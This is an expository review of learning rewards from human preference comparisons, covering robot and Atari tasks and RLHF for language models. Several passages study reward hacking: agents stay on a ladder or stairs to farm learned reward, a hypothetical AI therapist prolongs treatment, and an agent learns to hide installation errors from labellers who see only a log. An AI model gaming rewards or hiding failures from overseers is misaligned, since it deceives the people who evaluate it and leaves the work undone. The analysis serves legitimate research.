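*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* reaches a much worse result with labellers who judge by bootstrapped return, which adds the value of a segment's last state to the rewards inside it. The paper's example has three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal (wanted only because it leads to something else) and the terminal goal (wanted for itself). We can picture them as a waiting room, a flight of stairs and a prize.

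In each state the agent can move or stay. The waiting room has a reward of 0, and an attempt to leave it succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$. The stairs have a reward of −1, and moving from them always leads to the prize, which has a reward of $M$. After the prize the agent returns to the waiting room. The task never ends, and the aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

Let $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $M = 13$. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of ten steps in the waiting room, one on the stairs and one at the prize. It earns 12 in 12 steps, an average of 1 per step, which is the best possible. An agent does worst if it climbs the stairs and stays there, which earns an average of −1 per step.

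In an endless task, a state's value measures how much more reward the agent will collect from there than it would at its average rate, which here is 1 per step. We can set the waiting room's value to 0. An agent at the prize collects 13 and returns to the waiting room one step later, so the prize has a value of 13 − 1 + 0 = 12. An agent on the stairs loses 1 and reaches the prize one step later, so the stairs have a value of −1 − 1 + 12 = 10.

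Now suppose each pair of segments shows two different steps from the same state. For example, both segments start on the stairs, but the agent moves to the prize in one and stays in the other. The labeller's scores for the two segments differ by $12 - 10 = 2$, so 88% of labellers prefer the move to the prize. The fit, which assumes partial return, adds up the learned rewards of both states in each segment. The reward of the shared first state cancels, so the fit has to make the reward of the prize 2 higher than the reward of the stairs.

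The same happens with every other pair. The paper proves that if there are unlimited answers, and the comparisons link all the states together, the fitted reward equals the state value plus a constant:

$$\hat r(s) = V(s) + k$$

In the example, with $k = 0$, the learned rewards are 0 for the waiting room, 10 for the stairs and 12 for the prize. A full round trip earns $10 + 12 = 22$ in 12 steps, or 1.83 per step, whereas staying on the stairs earns 10 per step. The agent therefore stays on the stairs, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

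Most labellers said moving on from the stairs was better than staying, and the learned reward is higher for the prize than for the stairs. The agent still prefers the stairs because it can be on them at every step, while it can reach the prize only about once in 12 steps.

According to the paper, the agent ends up with the worst policy whenever

$$M > \frac{1 + \varepsilon + \varepsilon^2}{1 - \varepsilon^2}$$

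For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this means any prize above about 1.12. A prize below 1 wouldn't make up for the penalty for taking the stairs, so the learned reward misleads the agent in nearly every case where the trip is worth making. If the agent can leave the waiting room easily, the prize has to be larger for this to happen, above about 14 for $\varepsilon = 0.9$.

### How little value is enough

With longer segments, the fit recovers a mixture of reward and value. The paper therefore also considers learned rewards of the form

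$$\hat r = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V^*$$

where $\beta$ is the share of value in the mixture. (The learned reward may also differ from this mixture by a constant and a positive scale.) It calls such a mixture *conflation* of reward and value, and proves that even a small share leads to the worst policy if the prize is large enough and hard enough to reach.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $M = 13$, a share of about 20% is enough to keep the agent on the stairs. If leaving the waiting room instead takes 100 steps on average and the prize is worth 103, the best policy still earns 1 per step, but a share of about 2% is enough. When the prize is harder to reach, the stairs are worth more compared with the waiting room, and an agent can collect more by standing on them.

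These results come from one small example. The paper predicts the same problem wherever the states with the highest rewards are hard to revisit and other states have rewards well below average but are valuable and easy to revisit. It leaves a general theorem to future work. It also says its definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, because a learned reward is unlikely to be the same mixture of reward and value in every state. The paper still predicts that anticipated rewards will heavily influence the learned reward.

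Two of the paper's hypothetical cases show how this could matter outside a toy example. Therapists sometimes treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by having patients resist a compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and then for longer. An AI therapist that learned its reward from comparisons of these therapists' transcripts might get credit for each short exercise. A cured patient would leave, so the system could collect more credit by repeating short exercises and never moving on to longer ones. In the other case, people want an AI system to shut down, and the learned reward gives it credit for steps towards shutting down. The system can keep collecting that credit only while it is running.

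### Why advantage is safer than value

The same three states show why Knox and colleagues' result is much more reassuring. Suppose the labellers judge by regret and fitting the model gives a number for each action in each state. Moving has an advantage of 0 everywhere, staying in the waiting room has −1 and staying on the stairs has −2. An agent that maximises the average of these numbers always moves, which is the best policy.

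Regret subtracts the value of the state where each step starts, so the agent isn't rewarded again for staying in a high-value state. An agent gains 10 in value when it arrives on the stairs, but if it stays there, its next step starts from 10 and gains nothing. Bootstrapped return doesn't subtract the starting value, so every step that ends on the stairs gets the full 10.

The two papers also use different kinds of reward function. A reward that depends only on the state, as in the three-state theorem, gives the same value to arriving on the stairs and staying there. But a more flexible reward function would not by itself stop the agent from staying. Suppose the learned reward can depend on the whole step, and labellers who judge by bootstrapped return compare single steps from any state. Staying on the stairs then scores $-1 + 10 = 9$ per step, while the round trip averages 2.83.

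When labellers judge by regret, the choice of pairs matters. If both segments always contain a single step from the same state, the answers show which action is better in that state but not how its best action compares with the best action elsewhere. The learned reward can then include a different constant for each state, which can create loops that an agent gains reward by repeating. Comparing steps from different states prevents this, because these labellers rate any two optimal steps as equal.

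In the three-state example, adding a constant to the reward at every step does no harm, because the task never ends. The harm comes from the differences in learned reward between states, and collecting more comparisons would only make the estimates of those differences more accurate.

Subjects in the delivery study fell between the two models, weighting the value of a segment's last state by 0.94 and the value of its first by −0.53. As a rough calculation, suppose labellers applied these weights to single steps in the three-state example, and the fit recovered their scores. Staying on the stairs would score $-1 + 0.41 \times 10 = 3.1$ per step and the round trip would average 1.75, so the agent would stay on the stairs. It would leave only if the two weights differed in size by less than about 0.24. The weights come from another task and may not carry over, but they suggest that partly accounting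 for the starting state may not be enough.

### Atari with demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had already found that agents could exploit some learned rewards. They trained agents on nine games, using recordings of a person playing and comparisons of 25-step clips. The agent first imitated the recordings, then played the game itself and learned from the reward fitted to the comparisons. The largest label budget was 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start.

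Agents trained on both comparisons and demonstrations outperformed agents trained by imitation alone in at least seven games and surpassed the human player in two. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They helped most in games where an agent is unlikely to score by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress.

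A program that used the game's score produced most of the labels, but Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors and told them to judge only what they could see in the clips. The contractors' labels led to better play than the program's only in Beamrider, probably because the contractors had unintentionally shaped the reward. Their labels led to clearly worse play in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, which Ibarz and colleagues also attribute partly to attempts at shaping.

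Ibarz and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the learned rewards tended to be heavily shaped, giving credit when points were still to come. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. It learned to stay on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it jumped but missed, which suggests that the learned reward also gave credit for almost catching him. The paper treats credit for near misses as a separate fault, because a near miss doesn't lead to a catch.

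The ladder closely resembles the stairs in the three-state example, but it isn't clear evidence that labellers were thinking ahead. A program that labels clips by counting only the points in them can produce a similar reward, because fitting the reward gives some of the credit for a point to the steps before it. The agent may also have exploited a gap in the comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation when they trained a new agent on a frozen learned reward, with nobody comparing clips of its behaviour.

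New comparisons can correct the reward if labellers judge only what a clip shows. They would see that an agent waiting on the ladder scores no more than one waiting elsewhere, and the reward for the top rung would fall. Labellers who imagine the agent going on to take the key would keep preferring the ladder, so more comparisons from them would not correct the reward.

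## Judgements that do not add up step by step

Even if labellers ignore the future, they may not value a run as the sum of its steps. The order of events can matter. A robot should check that a room is empty before it locks the door, but a sum ignores order, so (a,b) and (b,a) get the same total in the a/b/c example. One moment can also outweigh the rest. If a robot waiter drops a tray on a guest, most people would call the evening a failure however many plates it carried, and a second dropped tray would hardly change their judgement. A sum counts both drops equally, and enough plates carried safely can always make up for them. An event may also matter only because of something that happened before the clip began. A clip of a robot walking towards a locked door looks the same whether or not the robot picked up the key a minute earlier, but the walk is useful only if it did.

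### The cold-water experiment

Psychologists have tested whether people add up experiences moment by moment. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) point out that summing over time obeys temporal monotonicity, their term for the rule that adding moments of misery to an experience should make it worse. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) gave people a choice that let them break this rule.

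In one trial, 32 male students each held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The researchers varied which trial came first. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the longer trial, even though the shorter one would have meant less total pain. Of the 21 whose reported discomfort fell by at least 2 points on a scale from 0 to 14 as the water warmed, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with only 5 of the other 11. Reporting discomfort continuously might have drawn the students' attention to particular moments, but 24 of 37 people also chose the longer trial in a repeat of the experiment without these reports.

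Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by the *peak-end* pattern, in which people judge an unpleasant episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments. An earlier study by Varey and Kahneman is closer to labelling, because its subjects judged somebody else's experience from a list of discomfort ratings taken every five minutes. The subjects considered the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although its total is higher (19 against 15). The average of its worst and last ratings is lower (6 against 8). Across all the episodes, the worst and last ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in the judgements, and adding the duration accounted for only 3% more.

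These studies don't show that people judge one-second clips by their peak and end. The episodes in them lasted from a minute to over an hour, and people judged them afterwards. The clips in a pair also usually have the same length, in which case ignoring duration can't change the answer. Kahneman and colleagues don't claim that people always neglect duration, and they suspect that the first moments sometimes dominate.

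If labellers give extra weight to the end of a clip, they will answer much like labellers who judge by what they expect to happen next, since both favour clips that end well. Expectations can't easily explain the cold-water result, because both trials ended with the hand out of the water.

Labellers who neglect duration could also spoil comparisons between segments of different lengths, which are one way to determine the constant in the reward. In the detour example, the direct exit is worth −2. A labeller who judges by the average step prefers the detour whether ordinary steps are worth −0.5 or −1.5, so their answer still doesn't show which way out is better.

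People may want events to happen in a particular order, but Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake. They don't believe that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept the hand in the water. A learned reward that reproduced this mistake could encourage an agent to follow a bad failure with a milder one. Researchers therefore have to decide which departures from step-by-step addition to keep, and they can't do so from the comparisons alone.

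### A reward with a memory

The problem of the key disappears if the state records whether the robot has it. "At the door with the key" and "at the door without it" are then different states with different rewards, and the rewards add up again. But the designer may not know in advance what the state has to record. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, train a network to work this out. ("Non-Markovian" means that the reward depends on the past as well as on the current state and action.) They write the value of a trajectory as

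$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}) \quad\text{with}\quad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

where $h$ is a hidden memory and $\delta$ the rule that updates it after every step. The network has to learn both $R$ and $\delta$.

Early and colleagues train their models on numerical scores for whole trajectories. In this kind of task, called *multiple-instance learning*, each label covers a "bag" of items and the program has to work out what each item contributed. Their models use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a list of numbers, its memory, forward and updates it at each step. The simplest version predicts the trajectory's score from the final memory and takes the change in this prediction from one step to the next as the reward, but it often gave poor estimates for single steps. The version that did best overall calculates a reward at every step from both the memory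 and the current step, then adds up the rewards.

In one of the five tasks Early and colleagues used, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already visited a key zone. On new trajectories, the average squared error in the predicted score was 7.8 for the model without a memory and 0.4 for the version that performed best overall. Programs supplied all the labels and scored trajectories exactly as the formula assumes. The researchers also knew that two numbers could store the relevant history in every task, so they gave the memory that size.

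### Weighting steps by context

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, let the reward depend on history and also let some steps count more than others. The score of a segment is

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

and the difference between two scores goes into the usual logistic function. Their network is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Its first part calculates the reward $\hat r_t$ from step $t$ and the steps before it. A second part uses the whole segment, including later steps, to calculate the weights.

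To do this, it computes two lists of numbers for each step, a query $q$ and a key $k$. The better the key of step $t$ matches the queries of all $H$ steps in the segment, the more weight the step gets:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{e^{\langle q_i, k_t\rangle}}{\sum_j e^{\langle q_i, k_j\rangle}}$$

The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. Suppose a robot makes three good steps worth 1 each and then falls, which is worth −3. With equal weights, the score is 0. If the fall has a weight of 0.7 and the other steps 0.1 each, the score is −1.8. Kim and colleagues found that, in one maze, the weights rose sharply when a four-legged robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

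However, the agent trains on the rewards without the weights. Suppose another robot stands still for four steps worth −0.5 each. Its score is −0.5 whatever the weights, so the model predicts that labellers prefer it to the robot that falls. But the unweighted rewards total −2 for standing still and 0 for falling, so an agent that maximises them would fall. Kim and colleagues suggest that future work use the weights in reinforcement learning.

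The researchers compared three-second clips themselves, answering between 100 and 1,000 questions per task. They then trained agents on recorded behaviour using three kinds of learned reward. The table gives average scores over eight runs, where 100 is expert performance, except for the robot arm, where it gives success rates.

| Reward | Mazes | Walking and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
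| Learned, each step on its own | 20 | 62 | 73% |
| Learned, with Early and colleagues' memory | 24 | 71 | 69% |
| Preference Transformer | 49 | 84 | 75% |
| True task reward | 59 | 84 | 79% |

The advantage didn't hold on every task. On one of the lifting tasks, for example, the per-step reward led to 91% success and the Preference Transformer to 87%. The test also used only half of Early and colleagues' method, because the agents didn't receive the memory.

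Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with a program that compared clips by adding up their true rewards. In the mazes, the Preference Transformer scored 50 and the per-step reward scored 26, almost the same gap as with human labels. The maze results therefore aren't good evidence that people judge clips in a way that a sum of rewards can't express. The walking and hopping tasks are better evidence, because the per-step reward scored 80 with the program's labels and only 62 with human ones. Labellers on these tasks were told to mark down unsteady or abnormal movement even when the robot had travelled further, so they may have been judging something that the true reward leaves out.

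The Preference Transformer also learned to make the Hopper do a double backflip from 300 comparisons, while an agent trained on a per-step reward failed. A reward for two rotations must depend on how many the robot has already made.

Later comparisons by Yuan and colleagues also favour models that use history. With labels from 100 people, PrefMMT, a more recent transformer, averaged 77 on walking and hopping tasks and 49 in mazes, compared with 61 and 26 for a per-step reward. With labels from ten people, PrefMMT averaged 73% success on robot-arm tasks, compared with 63% for the per-step reward. The per-step reward did slightly better than both transformer models on closing a window, where the robot repeats much the same movement each time. Yuan and colleagues didn't include the original Preference Transformer in these tests.

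### What a history-dependent reward costs

An agent may need memory to earn a reward that depends on history. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a three-square corridor, with a key on the left and a locked charger on the right. It should go left the first time it is in the middle square and right the second time. A policy based only on the current square can't distinguish the two visits.

Early and colleagues solve this by giving the learned memory to the agent as part of its observation. Agents using the best overall version performed nearly as well as agents given the true reward and the true hidden information, and outperformed them in two of the five tasks. Agents given the true reward but no hidden information performed poorly.

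More memory can also make training harder. When Kim and colleagues gave their agents the previous step's predicted reward as a simple form of history, the Preference Transformer's average score fell from 49 to 38 in the mazes and from 84 to 77 on the walking and hopping tasks. They suspect the learning algorithm caused the drop, because its settings had been chosen for agents without history.

A more flexible reward also has more values to learn. In the a/b/c example, a per-step reward has three values. If the reward also depends on the previous state, it has nine. If every ten-step trajectory can have its own value, there are 59,049, and comparisons of two-step segments no longer determine how to rank the trajectories.

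Networks need far fewer answers than this count suggests because they tend to give similar histories similar rewards. In two mazes with only 100 comparisons each, the Preference Transformer scored 70 and 65, while the per-step reward scored 31 and 19. But without a rule for adding up steps, whether short segments can determine the value of long runs depends on how well the network generalises.

The clip also limits the history a model can learn from. The Preference Transformer uses at most the last 100 steps, so it can't take account of a key the robot picked up 150 steps ago. Early and colleagues avoided this limit by labelling whole trajectories.

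### Labellers who disagree

Longer histories don't help when labellers want different things. Yuan and colleagues designed a model for this situation that mixes four reward estimators according to the segment. They tested it with labels from 10 to 100 people, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. With 10 people, it did about as well as PrefMMT, which has a single estimator. With 100, it averaged 84 on the walking and hopping tasks, compared with 77 for PrefMMT. When they also reversed 30% of the labels, the mixture kept 88% of its score and PrefMMT kept 74%.

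Yuan and colleagues think the estimators specialise in different criteria, such as stability and forward progress. Their main evidence is how well the resulting agents performed, which doesn't show whose criterion each estimator follows. In their table, the mixture scores 65 in one maze and PrefMMT scores 60, but they also cite that maze as evidence, saying PrefMMT did better there because labellers had fewer reasons to disagree.

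However the mixture divides the work, it ends up giving each segment one score. No set of scores can represent a group whose preferences form a cycle, even if every member of the group is consistent. Suppose labellers compare three ways of walking:

| Share of labellers | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 40% | fast, smooth, quiet |
| 35% | smooth, quiet, fast |
| 25% | quiet, fast, smooth |

Among labellers, 65% prefer a fast walk to a smooth one, 75% prefer smooth to quiet, and 60% prefer quiet to fast. No reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to rank fast above smooth, smooth above quiet, and quiet above fast. If labellers see each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives smooth the highest reward, because smooth wins 55% of its comparisons on average. The agent then always walks smoothly, although 65% of labellers would rather it walked fast.

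Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different goal, the *minimax winner*, which is a random mixture of behaviours that no alternative beats more than half the time. In this example, the robot would walk fast 50% of the time, smoothly 20% and quietly 30%. Each way of walking beats this mixture exactly half the time. Smooth walking gets the smallest share, even though it has the highest fitted reward.

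To find such a mixture, Swamy and colleagues have the agent compete with itself. Each new trajectory gets a reward equal to the share of the agent's recent trajectories that it beats, and this reward is divided evenly among the trajectory's steps. If the agent nearly always walks fast, a quiet walk wins about 60% of the time, so the agent starts to walk quietly more often. That makes smooth walking more successful. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average policy over training approaches the minimax winner.

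Swamy and colleagues' method found the minimax winner almost exactly in a test with three options and three groups of simulated labellers, while an agent trained on a fitted reward typically settled on a single option. In another test, the agent had to earn as much reward as possible without exceeding a limit on what it earned in the last quarter of the run. An agent that kept to the limit in every quarter could earn at most four times the limit. Swamy and colleagues' agent consistently earned more than that by holding back only in the last quarter, which the agent with a per-step reward often failed to do.

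The method learned at least as fast as reward fitting when the simulated labels followed an ordinary reward. But it did noticeably worse on some tasks when some labels were wrong, because it has no fitted model to average out the errors.

The method compares whole trajectories, so it doesn't require an assumption about how a trajectory's value depends on its parts. But each new trajectory must be compared with typically 10 to 100 others, which is too many for people to do throughout training. In practice, a model would have to predict people's judgements. Swamy and colleagues used programs that could make as many comparisons as necessary.

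### Events the labeller cannot see

A labeller who can't tell whether the robot at the locked door has the key may guess that the odds are even. Clips with and without the key then get the same credit, so the agent has less incentive to fetch it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this kind of guessing. Their labeller sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and prefers the run with the higher expected return under that belief.

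In one example, an AI agent installs software while the labeller sees only a log. The agent can run the installation normally or with error messages switched off. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4 and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5. If a labeller who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid an error and an 80% chance that it didn't try, the expected value is −1, so the empty log looks better than a visible error.

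If half of all attempts succeed, the true average is 1 for the normal installation and 0.5 for hiding errors, but to the labeller hiding errors appears to average 2.5. An agent trained on these comparisons will hide its errors. A more suspicious labeller could prevent this, but Lang and colleagues show that suspicion can cause the opposite problem. If a successful installation leaves the log empty and the labeller assumes that the agent did nothing, the agent may learn to produce a long log that the user doesn't want.

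They call these two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. In the first, labellers overestimate the agent's behaviour more than they would overestimate the best policy, and it looks better to them as a result. In the second, the agent reduces how much labellers underestimate it, but its true return is lower than the best policy's. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one must occur if the policy that looks best to labellers isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy isn't one that looks best. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same.) The apparent return of a policy equals

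$$\text{true return} + \text{average overestimate} - \text{average underestimate}$$

If a policy has a higher estimated return than the best policy but a lower true return, the estimate must overstate its return by more, or understate it by less, than it does for the best policy.

Knowing exactly what labellers see and believe may not be enough to fix this. In the installation example, the log looks the same after every success, whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If labellers consider both equally likely, their answers determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. A value of 6 for both fits their answers as well as 0 for an ordinary success and 12 for one with error messages switched off. The second pair of values would encourage the agent to switch off error messages, and no number of comparisons based on the log can rule it out.

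Lang and colleagues tested four simulated cases in which the usual method chose the wrong action. Taking the labeller's beliefs into account led to the right action in three of them. In one of those three, the labeller's answers still allowed other reward functions, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They knew the simulated labeller's beliefs exactly in every case. For real people, they suggest combining many easily collected judgements from a partial view with a few that take more effort to collect, in which the labeller sees everything.

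## Whole answers, turns and steps as segments in language-model training

In the robot and game tasks, people mostly judged short pieces of a run. When the agent is a language model, the labeller usually sees one prompt and two complete answers, and picks the better one. The segment is then a single decision, in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action.

A reward model $\hat r$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score. Researchers fit it with the usual logistic loss, but each side of a comparison has one score instead of a sum. The language model then trains to maximise the expected value of

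$$\hat r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. The second term penalises answers that have become much more likely than they used to be. It makes the model less likely to drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates.

This set-up avoids most of the difficulties with short clips. Both answers follow the same prompt, so neither has an easier start. If the exchange ends there, the labeller also doesn't have to guess what would happen next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between preference models effectively disappear when each segment is a single decision like this.

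### Conversations as one-step problems

Knox and colleagues examined the method developers used for ChatGPT and Sparrow, which were both designed for conversations of many turns. The reward model scores one reply, given everything said before it, and developers train the language model to maximise that score alone. If the score is read as a reward, as it usually is, this amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. Knox and colleagues call this decision unexplained, because rewards are normally summed over a sequence of decisions. The comparisons don't support the choice of zero either, since the discount factor can't be inferred from one-step segments.

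Suppose a user writes that a program crashes and asks for a fix. The model can guess at a fix, which earns a reward of 3 now and 1 on the next turn, or ask for the error message, which earns 1 now and 6 on the next turn. Asking earns more in total, 7 against 4. But labellers who count only the reward of the reply itself prefer the guess 88% of the time, so a model trained one turn at a time learns to guess.

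Knox and colleagues suggest reading the score as an optimal advantage instead. The guess falls 3 short of the best reply, so labellers who judge by regret prefer the question 95% of the time. A model that picks the highest-scoring reply then does what is best for the whole conversation, even though it considers only one turn. The code is the same under both readings, but the advantage reading needs no assumption about the discount factor.

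Labellers have to predict what the user will say next and how well the model will respond, and interpreting the score as an advantage does not make them better at this. If they prefer the guess because it looks more helpful, the model will learn to guess regardless of how researchers interpret the score.

The two readings also matter if someone adds up the scores over a conversation. Both answers in a comparison follow the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change the comparison, and the constant can differ between prompts. Suppose the reward model adds 2 to the score of every reply after a user has expressed confusion. No comparison would reveal the error, and it wouldn't affect one-turn training. But a model that maximised the total over the conversation would gain by keeping the user confused. A fitted advantage function can contain this error, although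 an exact one would not.

Knox and colleagues see reasons to learn a true reward for conversations, such as letting the model improve from long-term outcomes. They recommend fitting it under the regret model, though they say this is still a research challenge for language models. Another option is to have people compare stretches of conversation several turns long. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote in 2026 that training pipelines had not yet widely adopted such comparisons.

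### Dividing one judgement among tokens

Each answer is also a sequence, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the standard set-up, every token gets a reward of 0 except the last, which gets the reward model's score for the whole answer. Knox and colleagues regard writing the answer as choosing one very large action, because the user doesn't respond until it is complete. The training algorithm still has to work out which of perhaps several hundred tokens were responsible for the score.

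Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, gives every token in an answer the same credit. It samples several answers to the same prompt and measures how many standard deviations each score lies above or below the group's average. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, every token in the best answer gets +1.6. If that answer contains a wrong date, training makes the wrong date more likely along with everything else in the answer.

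Here the labeller has judged the whole, and the program has to work out the value of its parts. Christiano and colleagues faced the opposite problem of valuing the whole from judgements of parts.

### A reward for each phrase

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) learned a reward for each short stretch of text from ordinary comparisons of whole answers. They argue that a single token is too small a unit, because its contribution often depends on the tokens after it. Some tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, such as "Brit" and "ce", have no clear meaning on their own.

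Their method first cuts each answer into phrases. The next token is usually easy to predict inside a phrase and harder to predict at the start of a new one. A language model therefore calculates the entropy of its prediction at each position, a measure of uncertainty, and a new phrase begins wherever the entropy exceeds 1.75. The method worked about equally well with cutoffs up to 2.25, which gave phrases averaging 10 to 22 tokens, and less well with 1.5.

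The reward model then scores each phrase $a_t$, given the prompt and the text before it, $s_t$. The score of an answer with $T$ phrases is their average:

$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

and the loss for a comparison in which labellers prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ has the usual form:

$$-\log \text{logistic}\big(e(x,y^+) - e(x,y^-)\big)$$

Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at their data, where the preferred answers seemed better phrase for phrase. They note that other datasets may need a different rule.

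In the second stage, however, the language model trains to maximise the sum of the phrase rewards. An answer with four phrases worth 1 each has a higher average than one with ten phrases worth 0.6 each, but a lower sum (4 against 6). The fit uses averages, so it ranks the first answer higher, even though the second earns more reward in training. Averages also leave a constant in the rewards undetermined even when the answers differ in length, since adding 1 to every phrase's reward raises both averages by 1.

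Yin and colleagues normalize phrase rewards before adding them up. They estimate the mean and spread of the rewards at each relative position in an answer, then subtract the mean and divide by the spread. An average phrase then counts as 0, so adding more average phrases doesn't raise the total. If the mean were 0.7 everywhere and the spread 1, the two answers above would total 1.2 and −1, which ranks them in the same order as their averages do. They then split each phrase's reward evenly among its tokens.

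They fitted the reward models to a mix of about 700,000 comparisons, then trained Phi3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. For the baselines, they repeated both stages with other units. The "sentences" also end at commas and colons, so many are only clauses. Language models judged the results on three benchmarks. In the table, the AlpacaEval column gives win rates adjusted for answer length, Arena-Hard gives win rates against an early version of GPT-4, and MT-Bench gives average scores.

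| Unit that gets a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.9% | 25.1% | 7.33 | 1,473 |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% | 7.46 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | 7.51 | 2,626 |
| Phrase | 31.1% | 34.0% | 7.65 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 7.58 | 1,940 |

Phrase rewards scored highest on all three benchmarks, but their lead of about one point over sentence rewards on Arena-Hard could easily be chance, since that benchmark has only 500 questions. Phrase rewards also did best with two other starting models, including a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. With those models, token rewards did better than whole-answer rewards on every benchmark, so the poor Arena-Hard result for tokens in the table doesn't hold for every starting model.

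Yin and colleagues tested two hybrids that help to explain the gain. In the first, the phrase reward model scored only complete answers, and the AlpacaEval result was 27.2%, about the same as with an ordinary reward model. The phrase model was therefore no better at judging whole answers, and the gain came from feedback within the answer. In the second, an ordinary reward model scored phrases. The result fell to 14.4%, below the untrained model, and answers shrank to 691 characters, so a model that has learned to judge complete answers can't be relied on to judge unfinished ones.

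The details of the second stage mattered as much as the choice of unit. The AlpacaEval result was 19.6% with no correction to the scale and 17.3% with a single mean and spread for all positions. Giving each phrase's reward to one token, instead of splitting it evenly, produced longer answers and a lower AlpacaEval result of 26.0%, but a higher Arena-Hard result of 39.1%, so the even split is not clearly the best choice.

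### How finely to divide the credit

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that dividing credit more finely can make training less stable. People judge properties of sentences, such as whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate. One noisy score for a whole answer contains little information about individual tokens, so token rewards derived from it may mostly reproduce the reward model's quirks.

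Their method starts with the ordinary score of the complete answer. It replaces each sentence with alternatives, measures how the score changes, and uses the changes to give each sentence a share of the total. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The shares always add up to the original score, so an answer can't get a higher total simply by having more sentences, as it could if each sentence received its own positive reward.

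Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with this method and with versions that used only one of its two stages. Dividing credit only among tokens made training more prone to early instability at high learning rates, while dividing it only among sentences was steadier. The full method reached the highest reward. When GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with those of a model trained in the standard way, the full method lost 36.5% of the comparisons and tied 10.5%. Its advantage over the token-only version was smaller, with 41.6% lost and 9.8% tied. The sentence stage also slows training, because the reward model has to score many altered answers.

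Token-level credit can also work if it only adjusts the size of each update. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, keep GRPO's score for the answer, $A$, but distribute it unevenly over the $T$ tokens:

$$\tilde A_t = A \cdot T \cdot \frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A d_j/\tau}}$$

Here $d_t$ estimates how much the reward would rise if the model became more likely to write token $t$. The estimate comes from the gradient of the reward model, which measures how the reward responds to small changes in the input. The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the distribution is.

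Suppose an answer has three tokens with $d_t$ of 1, 0 and −1, and both $A$ and $\tau$ are 1. The tokens then get 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 1 each. If $A$ is −1, the third token gets −2.00, because making that token less likely should raise the reward most. The average stays at $A$ and each token's value keeps the sign of $A$, so no token in a good answer is penalised.

This method had higher average scores than GRPO on all four measures, for two versions each of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. One measure was the score from the reward model used in training, and the credit also depends on that model. The reward model responds to tokens with a high $d_t$, but a person might not have praised them.

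### Labels on reasoning steps

A solution to a maths problem has natural parts that people can judge. An *outcome label* records whether the final answer is correct, and a *process label* records whether a particular step is correct. The best-known early work on process labels is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the paper released a dataset of step labels called PRM800K and showed that such labels can improve reasoning.

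Because human step labels are expensive, researchers looked for ways to derive step labels from outcomes. Math-Shepherd has a language model finish the solution several times from each step and uses the results to label the step. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a set-up with 15 solutions per question and 8 continuations from every intermediate step. If each solution has ten intermediate steps, that makes 1,200 continuations per question.

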